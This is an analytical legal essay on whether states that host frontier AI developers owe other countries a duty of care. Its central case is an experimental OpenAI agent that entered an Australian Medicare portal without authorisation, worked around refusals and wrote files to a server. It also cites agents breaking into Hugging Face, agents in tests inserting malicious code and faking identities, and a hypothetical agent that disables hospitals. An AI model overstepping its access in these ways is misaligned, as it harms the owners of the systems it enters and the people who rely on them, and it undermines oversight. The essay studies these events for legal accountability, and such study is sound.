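The comparison helps the case for a duty over AI in two ways. Customary law can apply to a technology before anyone has deployed it. Sulyok, citing *Corfu Channel*, also bases the duty of prevention on a broader principle about the use of territory, so the duty could extend beyond environmental harm.

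However, foreseeability is easier to establish for geoengineering than for frontier AI. Geoengineering is meant to change the atmosphere that all countries share, and scholars who say its harm is foreseeable can cite high-confidence statements by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change about what would happen if the spraying ended. A frontier model is not designed to affect the physical world outside the host state, and experts dispute whether an AI system could cause human extinction. The comparison is closer for a narrower danger that tests can measure, such as a model's ability to break into the software of a foreign power grid.

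### What could a government claim not to know by late 2026?

No major host state could credibly claim to be unaware of catastrophic AI risk. The United States and China were among 28 countries that agreed to co-operate on AI at a summit in Britain in November 2023. In their declaration, the countries called many of the risks "inherently international in nature". China's representative at the summit described AI technologies as "uncertain, unexplainable". Two months earlier, Britain's deputy prime minister had told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Druzin and colleagues use such statements to show how seriously politicians take the threat. In a legal dispute, the statements would be evidence of what governments knew, but not of how likely a catastrophe is.

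A scientific assessment such as the 2026 International AI Safety Report would carry more weight on that point. A government may disagree with it, but would struggle to claim that it had no access to the science. The ICJ required states to seek out such information and made allowances only for those that lack the capacity to do so. The United States and China could not rely on that exception.

Developers' own tests provide more specific knowledge. If a company finds that its model can attack hospital software, the danger comes from existing technology, and a regulator with the results knows which product needs safeguards. A host state that never asked for such results would have to explain why. Incidents also provide evidence of risk. After an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal in 2026, a government could hardly call unauthorised access by AI agents purely hypothetical.

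If tests show that a model could do disastrous damage, the ordinary no-harm rule may apply even if an attack is unlikely, provided the rule covers software. A claimant may then not need to rely on the precautionary principle.

A government can still honestly say that it does not know how likely human extinction is, or how or when it might happen. Under the ICJ's approach, that ignorance would not excuse it from examining plausible warnings. If it examined them with competent experts and concluded that the risk was negligible, its position would be much stronger, but sincerely believing that conclusion would not be enough. The ICJ said that judges should determine objectively whether a risk of significant harm exists, so judges could find that a well-informed government would have reached a different conclusion.

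## Did the United States owe Australia a duty over the OpenAI agent that entered a Medicare portal?

On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent entered a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. If the no-harm rule covers software at all, the United States owed Australia some care over such experiments. But Australia would struggle to show a breach, because the agent did little damage and the US government had less reason to expect such an intrusion in June than it did a few months later.

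### The entry and the late notice

OpenAI was testing an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia portal, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was already early morning on 19 June in Canberra.

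The portal contains aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI said that the agent had examined source code and accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but that the company had found no evidence of access to individual patient records. The agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI's statement about credentials conflicts with its first email to Services Australia, which said the company had found no evidence of access to them.

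OpenAI's models also accessed systems at the institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, at first thought these contacts were "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to Australian government websites, not just the Medicare portal.

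OpenAI did not notice the Medicare entry for almost two months. It had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests that it began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later, and on 15 September the agency alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity and signals intelligence. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

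### Australia's response

Albanese complained in person to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether Australian law was fit for AI, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the main ones:

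- The government should consider mandatory, time-bound reports of AI safety incidents, including cyber incidents that agents cause.
- It should explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers who disclose them.
- Officials should consider changes to the criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model that it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

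EconoTimes points out that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

The proposed offence resembles the no-harm rule, except that the duty to take reasonable steps would fall on a company instead of a state. Australia would in effect be trying to make foreign developers take the care that it might otherwise expect their host state to enforce. Edison reports in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that it is still unclear how the offence would apply to companies based outside Australia.

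No one has been prosecuted over the incident under existing Australian law. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that unauthorised-access offences fit AI agents poorly because prosecutors would have to prove the company's intention or knowledge. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

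These complaints and proposals are all about OpenAI. No state, including Australia, appears to have publicly accused the United States of breaking international law over the incident, and there seems to be no published legal analysis of US responsibility for it. The lawyers in Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, for example, discuss whether developers can be liable for what their agents do. Any assessment of US responsibility therefore has to work from the general rules.

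Australia's silence on US responsibility is weak evidence that it thinks no duty exists, because a minor intrusion by a private company may not call for a legal accusation. Australia also had diplomatic reasons for restraint, since its social media ban and levies on platforms had already angered the Trump administration, as TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports. Still, an accusation against the United States would have been valuable evidence for a customary rule on AI.

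### Was it the United States' own act?

The United States is almost certainly not responsible for the agent's conduct itself. OpenAI is a private company, and the model was researching Australian medicine spending for OpenAI's own internal evaluation. Nothing made public suggests that the US government instructed OpenAI to enter the portal or controlled the test. The analysis would be different if an American intelligence agency had asked for the data. Without such involvement, the United States could be responsible only for its own failure to take care.

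### What did the US government know in June?

The United States knew that advanced AI was making cyberattacks more dangerous. On 22 June, four days after the entry, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI was rapidly increasing the scale and speed of cyber threats (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). Agencies in five countries usually need time to agree on a joint statement, so American officials probably held this view before 18 June. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had published a similar warning on 30 April.

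These warnings were mainly about attackers who use AI. No attacker directed the Medicare agent, which was working on a research task and continued after the portal refused it access. The Five Eyes agencies also issued guidance on the security risks of AI agents, which is more relevant to this incident. But that guidance may not have existed in June, because the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described it on 24 July as "recently released".

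The clearest public evidence of agents breaking into outside systems on their own came in July. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests, according to Sibenco. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the Medicare entry may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The United States could fairly say that in June it had no comparable case to learn from.

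Australia could answer that due diligence includes looking for dangers. An American inspector who visited OpenAI on 17 June, before the intrusion, could have learned that the company was testing an agent with reduced safeguards and internet access. This test is the equivalent of the corroded tank in the earlier example of the chemical plant. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the company could have prevented the hack simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

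Walsh spoke after the event, when the danger was obvious, but a court would have to judge what a well-informed government should have known in June. On the public evidence, Australia could probably show that the US government should have foreseen some danger from such tests, but not that it should have expected an agent to break into a foreign government's website.

### What could the United States have done?

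The US government showed in the same month that it had ample means to control a frontier developer. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export control directive to block all foreign nationals from two of the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic knew where its users were but could not check their citizenship. Within hours it shut off access for everyone worldwide, according to Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, academics at Queensland University of Technology.

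The directive shows that a US agency could get a leading developer to act very quickly. It is weaker evidence that the government could have prevented the Medicare entry, because it restricted who could use two finished models, whereas the Medicare agent was an internal model with no foreign user. A similar order to OpenAI would not have stopped the test. The government would have needed a rule about how companies run their experiments, such as a requirement to isolate them from the internet.

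It may also have lacked a clear legal power to issue such a rule. Even the Anthropic directive had a disputed basis, because some experts doubt that export controls cover remote access to a model that stays in the United States. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expect the government would change its regulations if a challenge on this ground succeeded. In any case, a gap in American law would not be a good defence, as Britain found when the United States brought the *Alabama* claim.

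The shut-off also caused disruption abroad, since researchers and clinicians in Australia lost access without warning. Isolating a risky test would have been far less disruptive than withdrawing a product worldwide.

Published accounts of the incident do not mention any American agency that had approved or supervised the test by June. OpenAI found the intrusion through its own review. In September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control superintelligence, according to The Irish Times. A state can reject international control and still regulate carefully at home, so his statement is not an admission of neglect. But if Australia made a claim, the United States would have to point to some system of rules and supervision that covered such tests. Relying on OpenAI to supervise itself would probably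 not be enough.

### Was the harm significant?

The United States probably did not owe Australia a duty over the agent. The threshold for harm is low, but it requires a real, measurable detrimental effect. The agent saw non-public files about a portal for aggregate statistics, and neither government nor company has found that it exposed anyone's personal information. Australia's leaders have also weakened any claim. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and Albanese said in November that the direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

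The costs of Australia's forensic investigation and of securing the portal are measurable, but they are a poor basis for a claim. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal did not award the United States the cost of its investigations, although the tribunal was interpreting a particular convention. Some of Australia's spending would also go toward replacing an outdated system that the government already had reason to replace.

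The lack of significant harm would not completely defeat Australia's case, because a state can breach its duty to assess a risk without causing such harm, as Costa Rica did with its border road. Australia could argue that an agent able to get into this portal might have got into something much more important, and that the United States had never required anyone to assess that danger. This is Australia's best argument, but it depends on applying the ICJ's environmental procedures to software, one of the most disputed steps in the subject.

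The *Corfu Channel* duty would help Australia less, because it depends on the state's knowledge, and in June not even OpenAI knew about the entry. Australia would also have to show that the agent's access violated its sovereignty, and states disagree about whether such access does.

Human rights law adds nothing to Australia's case. The agent did not endanger anyone's life, so the right to life was not at issue, and there was no foreign victim whose relationship to the United States a court would need to examine.

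### Did anyone owe Australia notice?

International law places duties to warn on states, so the no-harm rule did not require OpenAI to warn Australia. Australian law doesn't seem to have required the company to give notice either. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to give notice, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

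Whether the United States owed Australia a duty depends on whether anyone in the US government knew about the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. If OpenAI told a US agency during those four weeks, and the International Law Commission's articles apply to software, the agency should have told Australia, because someone else could still have found the weakness in the portal after the intrusion ended. No public evidence shows that US officials knew.

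A host state that requires no incident reports could argue that it didn't know about an incident, though the ICJ's climate opinion weakens that defence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Australian parliamentarians the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A host state could require developers to report incidents to a public authority at once, even if their information is incomplete, and the authority could then warn other governments.

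### Sixty deaths in two countries

Suppose that in March 2027 another American developer tests an experimental agent on its own servers and asks it to compare medicine prices. Although nobody told it to attack anything, the agent gets into an Australian hospital's systems and disables them. Five hours later it does the same to a hospital in the Philippines. Forty patients die in the Australian hospital and twenty in the Philippine one.

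| Question | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Hospitals, March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company's conduct attributable to the United States? | No | No |
| Does the no-harm rule cover software? | Disputed | Still disputed, but the harm is now physical |
| Could the US government foresee the danger? | In general terms | Yes |
| Did it have the means to act? | Yes | Yes |
| Had it taken reasonable measures? | Doubtful | Depends on what it did after the 2026 incidents |
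| Was the harm significant? | Probably not | Yes |
| Did it owe notice? | Only if officials knew of the entry | Yes, once officials knew of the first attack |
| Was there a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life? | No | Probably, though jurisdiction over the victims is disputed |

Two facts have changed. The deaths make the harm significant and bring in the right to life, and the later date makes the danger easier to foresee. If the same sixty patients had died in June 2026, the United States could still have argued that it had little warning of agents that attack outside systems without instructions.

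By March 2027 that argument would be very weak. The government would know about Hugging Face, Anthropic's disclosures and the Medicare portal. It could also have read that Britain's AI Security Institute found agents taking unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Live Science. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to get its changes accepted. Due diligence doesn't require the government to have predicted which hospitals would fail, which would have been impossible.

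The United States' best defence would be the care it had taken in the meantime. OpenAI says it has added network restrictions and monitoring since the Medicare incident. These measures show that precautions were available, so a government would find it hard to explain not requiring them of every developer. The United States would probably have breached no duty, despite the sixty deaths, if it had required isolation, inspected the companies and penalised those that disobeyed, and the agent had still escaped through a flaw that no competent inspector would have found. If it had instead relied on the companies' promises, Australia and the Philippines would have a strong case, provided that the no-harm rule covers software.

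To get compensation, each government would also have to prove that the failure caused the deaths. The United States might reply that the hospitals had neglected their own security. This argument would be strongest if a hospital had ignored a specific warning, as Services Australia might have done if it had left OpenAI's email unread. The Australian families could also bring a right-to-life claim against Australia for failing to protect its hospitals, without having to show that they were within a foreign state's jurisdiction.

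The Philippines has another argument. Suppose the Australian government calls Washington an hour after the first hospital fails. American officials then know that an agent is attacking hospitals, and they have four hours to warn other governments and order the developer to shut it down. Anthropic's response to the June directive suggests that a developer could comply in that time. If the officials do nothing, the twenty deaths in the Philippines follow a much more specific failure than the forty in Australia.

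The same four hours matter to the human rights claim. Even on a strict reading, the impact on the patients is direct, because no human decision came between the agent's actions and the deaths. The United States could object that the earlier incident did not make the deaths foreseeable, because reading files on a statistics portal is very different from disabling a hospital. But an agent that works around refusals and writes to servers it was never meant to enter can obviously damage them by accident.

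Jurisdiction over the patients remains the main obstacle. The twenty patients in the Philippines have the better claim because American officials knew of the attacks and could have stopped them, which makes their situation similar to the Italian shipwreck case. The dissenters in the shipwreck case would probably still say that the patients were never under American control.

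## Which host states are bound, and who could hold them to account?

Australia and the Philippines could prove every element of a breach in the hospital case and still have no court that could hear it. If the no-harm rule covers software, it binds every host state under customary international law, including the two largest, the United States and China. But an international court can decide a case against a state only with that state's consent, and these two have consented to very little.

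### What each host state has accepted

A state can accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance for disputes with any other state that has done the same. Lawyers call this compulsory jurisdiction, although no state has to accept it. Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee about a state only if it has joined the Covenant's Optional Protocol.

| Host state | Party to the Covenant | Accepts individual complaints under the Covenant | Accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction |
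|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, since 1992 | No | No; gave notice of withdrawal in 1985 |
| China | No; signed in 1998 but has not ratified | No | No; disowned an earlier government's acceptance in 1972 |
| United Kingdom | Yes, since 1976 | No | Yes, with wide exceptions |
| France | Yes, since 1980 | Yes, since 1984 | No; withdrew in 1974 |
| Canada | Yes, since 1976 | Yes, since 1976 | Yes, with wide exceptions |

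China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *International Human Rights Materials*. As a signatory, China must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but the Covenant's specific provisions do not yet bind it, as Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China* explains. The Dutch government's treaty database page, *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, lists China among the parties, probably because the Covenant applies in Hong Kong and Macao.

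Of the five states, only France and Canada appear in the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, the official list of states that accept complaints. France accepts complaints only from people "subject to the jurisdiction of the French Republic", so a foreign victim would still have to show that they fell under French jurisdiction. It also excludes any matter that another international body is examining or has already considered.

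The Inter-American Court's test is more favourable to foreign victims, but it does not help them against the United States or Canada, because neither has joined the American Convention.

Seventy-five states accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction now that Iceland has joined them, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief* (2026). That is fewer than two in five UN members. The British and Canadian declarations, reproduced in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, leave little room for a claim. Both countries require six months' written notice of a case and may change their terms with immediate effect. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, concludes that Canada can therefore decide whether anyone ever sues it this way, and that Britain's acceptance probably has no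 real effect either.

If the agent that attacked the two hospitals had come from a Canadian developer, Australia could not use Canada's declaration, which excludes disputes with other Commonwealth members. The Philippines could give notice, but Canada could change its terms within six months. Canada could also rely on the Philippines' exceptions, because each state can invoke the other's. One exception covers any dispute that the Philippines itself "considers to be essentially within its domestic jurisdiction", and Canada could try to say the same about how it regulates its companies.

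### Could a host state exempt itself by objecting?

Under the persistent objector rule, a custom does not bind a state that opposed it while it was forming. In a 1951 dispute over fishing waters, the ICJ said that a supposed ten-mile limit for bays would in any event not have applied to Norway, because Norway had always opposed it.

No host state can credibly claim exemption from the basic no-harm rule. The United States relied on it against Canada in *Trail Smelter*, Canada did not question it, and Britain relied on a version of it in *Corfu Channel*. China does not appear to have opposed it, and a state that objected for the first time now would be too late to exempt itself.

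A state could more plausibly object to a new rule specific to software or AI. If such a rule began to form, Britain, Canada and the United States could build on their statements that norms for cyberspace are voluntary. France could not easily object, because it has accepted an obligation in cyberspace. But if a court held that the no-harm rule had covered software all along, the three governments' statements would probably count as a misreading of an existing duty, and misreading a duty does not exempt a state from it.

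### A claim by the injured state

A government without a usable declaration can still bring a case to the ICJ in three ways. The two states can agree to submit the dispute, the defendant can consent after the other side has filed, or a treaty between them can give the Court jurisdiction over disputes about that treaty. The *Trail Smelter* and *Alabama* tribunals heard their cases because the two governments had agreed to arbitrate. Such agreements are most likely between friendly states that want to settle a quarrel. Australia and the United States could conceivably make one, but Australia could not insist on it.

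The injured state must also have a dispute with the host state itself. The Marshall Islands sued Britain over nuclear disarmament in 2014, but the ICJ dismissed the case two years later because Britain could not have known that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of a breach. Britain then added the main points of its defence to its declaration, as the government told Parliament in a 2017 statement, *International Court of Justice*. Australia has complained about OpenAI, but to meet this requirement it would have to accuse the United States.

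If the ICJ did have jurisdiction, it could order a host state to stop a breach and pay compensation, and it could issue binding interim orders while the case was pending. Enforcement falls to the UN Security Council, where four of the five host states in the table have a veto. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment that Nicaragua had won against it.

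### A claim by any state

States owe some duties to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*). Any state may object to a breach of such a duty, even if it has suffered no damage itself. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the objecting state may demand that the breach stop and that the wrongdoer compensate the victims.

If a duty is owed to all states, other states could complain when the injured government depends on the host state for its defence and does not dare to. In the 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate is owed to all states, because every state has an interest in the climate. That reasoning fits an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could stop much better than an attack on one hospital, which mainly concerns two governments.

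But an *erga omnes* duty does not remove the need for consent. In 1995 the ICJ declined to decide Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor. Every state had to respect the East Timorese people's right to self-determination, but the Court would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction. Ireland or Kenya would face the same obstacle as Australia in bringing a claim over an American developer.

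### Countermeasures

An injured state may take countermeasures without a court's permission. It may suspend an obligation it owes the wrongdoing state to make that state comply. After the hospital attack, Australia might stop honouring an agreement to share certain data with American agencies until the United States brought risky tests under control.

The 2001 articles on state responsibility limit the use of countermeasures. The injured state must first call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to protect its rights. Its countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and must end when the breach ends. The articles leave open whether an uninjured state may also take countermeasures.

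The greatest risk is being wrong about the law. If the no-harm rule turned out not to cover software, Australia would have broken its own agreement without justification. An unfriendly but lawful measure would be safer, because Australia would not have to prove a breach by anyone. It could, for example, bar the developer's products from its market, provided that no trade agreement forbade this. But either kind of pressure depends on having something that the host state values, and most countries have little that the United States or China would miss.

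### An advisory opinion

The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question. Host states cannot veto the request, and the Court does not need their consent to answer it. No UN body appears to have asked for an opinion on AI yet.

A request for an advisory opinion on AI might take about as long as the one on climate change, which the Court received in April 2023 and answered in July 2025. Ninety-one states and other entities filed statements on that request, the most in any advisory proceeding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. Statements on AI would be valuable in themselves, because many governments would have to say for the first time whether they think the no-harm rule covers AI.

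The request for an advisory opinion would probably have to come from the General Assembly. In 1996 the ICJ turned down the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because it fell outside the agency's work, but answered a similar question from the General Assembly on the same day. A request about AI could also strengthen the host states' position. The judges might confine the no-harm rule to the environment, which would give host states a much stronger defence than the present uncertainty does.

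### Human rights reviews

Parties to the Covenant must report regularly to the Human Rights Committee, as the Government of Canada's *Reports on United Nations human rights treaties* describes for Canada. The Committee questions each government and publishes recommendations. It could ask the United States, which it reviewed in October 2023, what the government does to stop AI developers from endangering lives abroad. The Committee would not need a complaint, an identified victim or a death to ask. But its recommendations are not binding, and years pass between reviews. The United States could also repeat its long-held view that the Covenant does not protect people outside its territory. China is not subject to this review except for Hong Kong and Macao.

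Under Article 41 of the Covenant, the Committee can hear one state's complaint against another if both have accepted the procedure, as the United States, Australia and the Philippines have. The procedure leads only to a report and an attempt at conciliation, and no state appears to have used it. But a government that wanted to put the jurisdiction argument to the United States formally would have few other routes that the United States has already accepted.

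### Domestic courts

Foreign families would find it very hard to sue the US government in its own courts. When the United States ratified the Covenant, it declared that the main provisions were not self-executing, so judges cannot apply them without further legislation. The statute that allows negligence claims against the government excludes those that arise in a foreign country.

A claim against the developer is more promising, but it can fail before a judge considers the merits. In 1986 an American court sent the claims over the Bhopal gas disaster to India because it considered Indian courts more suitable. The families in the hospital case could reply that the servers, records and engineers are all in the United States. They could also sue at home and then ask an American court to enforce the judgment. Winning would get them money from the company, but not a finding that the host state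 had neglected a duty.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States has become more hostile to international oversight of AI. In the Security Council in September 2026, Kratsios rejected any globalist scheme to control superintelligence. A year earlier, he had told the Council that he rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In both speeches he opposed giving power to international institutions, but he did not clearly object to the no-harm rule.

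In January 2026 a White House memorandum listed the International Law Commission among 66 international organisations and bodies that the United States would leave. For UN bodies, leaving means ending participation and funding as far as the law allows. The Commission consists of individual experts elected by the General Assembly, so its project on due diligence can continue. If the United States also stops commenting on the Commission's work, it will lose a good opportunity to record the objections that the persistent objector rule requires.

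China's official texts are more supportive of the UN but say little about liability. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that countries should respect other states' sovereignty and obey their laws when supplying them with AI products and services. It also supports talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Another government could quote the passage on sovereignty against China if a Chinese model caused damage abroad, but the passage is about supplying products and does not mention accidents during research inside China. China's support for the UN also does not extend to international tribunals. It took no part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and it rejected the award in 2016.

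### The compensation gap

Many victims would receive nothing even if a host state had a perfect record in court. A state that took due care owes them no compensation, the 2006 principles on operators' liability are not binding, and the developer may be unable to pay.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for solutions in other fields where accidents cross borders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines regardless of who was at fault, even in countries with weak courts. The treaties on nuclear accidents go further. They make a reactor's operator liable without fault and channel all claims to that operator, so victims do not have to work out which supplier made the mistake. The operator is liable even if terrorists caused the accident. A similar rule for AI would answer the objection that a criminal, not the developer,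 decided to make the pathogen.

Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, compensation for a nuclear accident comes in three layers: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state where the reactor stands, and €300 million from the member states together.

Tran sees several obstacles to copying nuclear liability rules for AI. Governments would have to define an "AI incident". A reactor has one obvious operator, whereas an AI product may involve a large developer and a small company in a poor country that adapted its model, and the small company could not afford the liability. Minimum insurance requirements could exclude poorer countries. If governments covered the largest losses, taxpayers would bear the risk while developers kept the profits. Rivalry between the United States and China makes any agreement harder, and China has not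 joined either of the main nuclear liability regimes. Tran does not propose a design and expects any arrangement to be imperfect.

Tran also suggests that government delay may be less dangerous after an AI incident than in a pandemic or a financial crash, which weakens the case for public money. That may be true of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it is hard to reconcile with Tran's own warning that some AI harms could exceed the capacity of any single state.

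Compensation fails for harms of that size, however well governments design it. The three layers of the Paris Convention add up to €1.5 billion, while payments for the Fukushima disaster have passed ten trillion yen, tens of times as much. A pandemic that killed millions would bankrupt any developer and might overwhelm the host state's treasury and courts. Money cannot restore the dead, and nobody would be left to claim it after human extinction. The threat of liability also does much less to deter such harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. It has the same financial reason to avoid a disaster that would barely bankrupt it as one a hundred times worse.

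### What an unenforced duty can still do

A sceptic could fairly conclude that states are free to ignore a duty that no court can enforce. French nuclear testing partly supports this view and partly contradicts it. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric tests in the Pacific. France refused to appear, and in January 1974 it withdrew its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. Later that year it announced that it would move its tests underground. The Court treated the announcement as legally binding and closed the cases. France therefore stopped the tests its neighbours had called illegal, even though it denied the Court's authority, but nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed, because public protest and progress in French engineering probably mattered as well.

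Legal duties also give diplomats something definite to ask for. If the United States has a duty to warn Australia about dangerous tests, Australia can ask why it received no warning, rather than asking for information as a favour. Officials in Washington who want stricter rules can then cite that question in their own arguments.

National courts can sometimes order a state to meet an international duty. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, although no international court had ruled against the country. The court relied on the European Convention's protection of life and of private and family life, and used the no-harm principle to reject the government's argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. The order protected people living in the Netherlands,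 and American courts are less willing to give orders of this kind. The case would be a closer precedent for a developer in France, where residents have the same Convention rights and could ask their own judges to make the state regulate the developer.

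## Must national AI laws count harms abroad?

A host state can protect people abroad only through its own laws and officials. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models. Such laws could count foreign harms in their definitions of harm, in how officials weigh risks, and in the remedies they give victims. No international court has said whether a state must do any of these for AI, and the answer probably differs for each.

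### How three laws define harm

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The January print of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way as California's law. The *EU AI Act* (2024) instead requires developers to deal with "systemic risk" from general-purpose models.

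| Law | Harm it addresses | Harm abroad |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, State of California | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Silent |
| RAISE Act, New York State Senate | The same thresholds | Silent |
| EU AI Act, European Union | Risks "having a significant impact on the Union market", which developers must assess "at Union level" | Mostly excluded |

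The two American laws refer to "people" without specifying where they must be. Under the word's ordinary meaning, the sixty patients who died in Australia and the Philippines in the earlier example would pass the threshold of fifty if the two attacks were a single incident. Neither definition is limited to local victims, although the legislatures had local interests in mind. California's findings mention benefits "for Californians", and New York's mention benefits "for New Yorkers". New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but that condition does not restrict where the victims are.

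The reporting rules vary more. California's developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the report to the federal government and to state bodies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's deadline is 72 hours, and its new office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include the Australian government. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the people at risk were in Manila, that authority could arguably be a Philippine one.

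OpenAI probably had no duty under California's law to report the Medicare intrusion, because loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. This result does not depend on the target being in Australia.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly. It aims to protect people against harmful effects "in the Union", and a blackout in Lagos would be a systemic risk only if it affected the European market. A pandemic would qualify because it would reach Europe too. Yet the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes the death of a person and has no explicit geographic limit. A developer might therefore have to report a death in Lagos to the EU's AI Office without having been required to assess the risk beforehand.

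The Act also excludes most research and testing before a model goes on the market, so an experiment like the one behind the Medicare intrusion might fall outside it. However, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a lawyer could argue that running an agent on the live internet counts as such testing. These provisions come from the 2024 text, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, has since amended, including by postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

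### Does the definition have to include foreigners?

The argument for a duty is that a state can't take care to prevent a harm that its regulator is not allowed to consider. If a statute defined harm as harm to residents, an official who ordered an expensive safeguard to protect a foreign city would exceed her powers, and the developer could ask a court to cancel the order. The host state would have made itself unable to do what the no-harm rule requires, and it could not use its own statute as an excuse. The 2001 articles on prevention also require a risk assessment to cover effects on people in other states.

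The argument against requiring national AI laws to count harms abroad is that the no-harm rule is an obligation of conduct and leaves the choice of means to the state. A regulator who prevents a reactor meltdown to protect the nearest town also protects the town across the border. If safeguards for residents protect foreigners just as well, it hardly matters whether the statute mentions harms abroad. A host state could also protect foreigners under another law, such as its export controls.

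The argument against seems right for a law that simply doesn't mention foreigners. California and New York don't breach any international duty by this omission, since nothing in their definitions stops an official from considering foreigners. But the argument holds only if foreigners get the same protection as residents, which isn't always the case.

**Models sold only abroad.** The EU Act defines "placing on the market" as making a model available on the Union market, so its duties on systemic risk would apparently not apply to a French developer that offered a model only to customers in Africa and Asia. This worry is realistic, because European chemical companies have long exported pesticides that European farmers may not use. The American laws avoid the problem. California's covers making a model available to any third party, and New York's covers models developed in the state, wherever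 the customers are.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. That protects Europeans, but the Act's definitions of withdrawal and the market cover only the EU, so the same model could stay on sale elsewhere.

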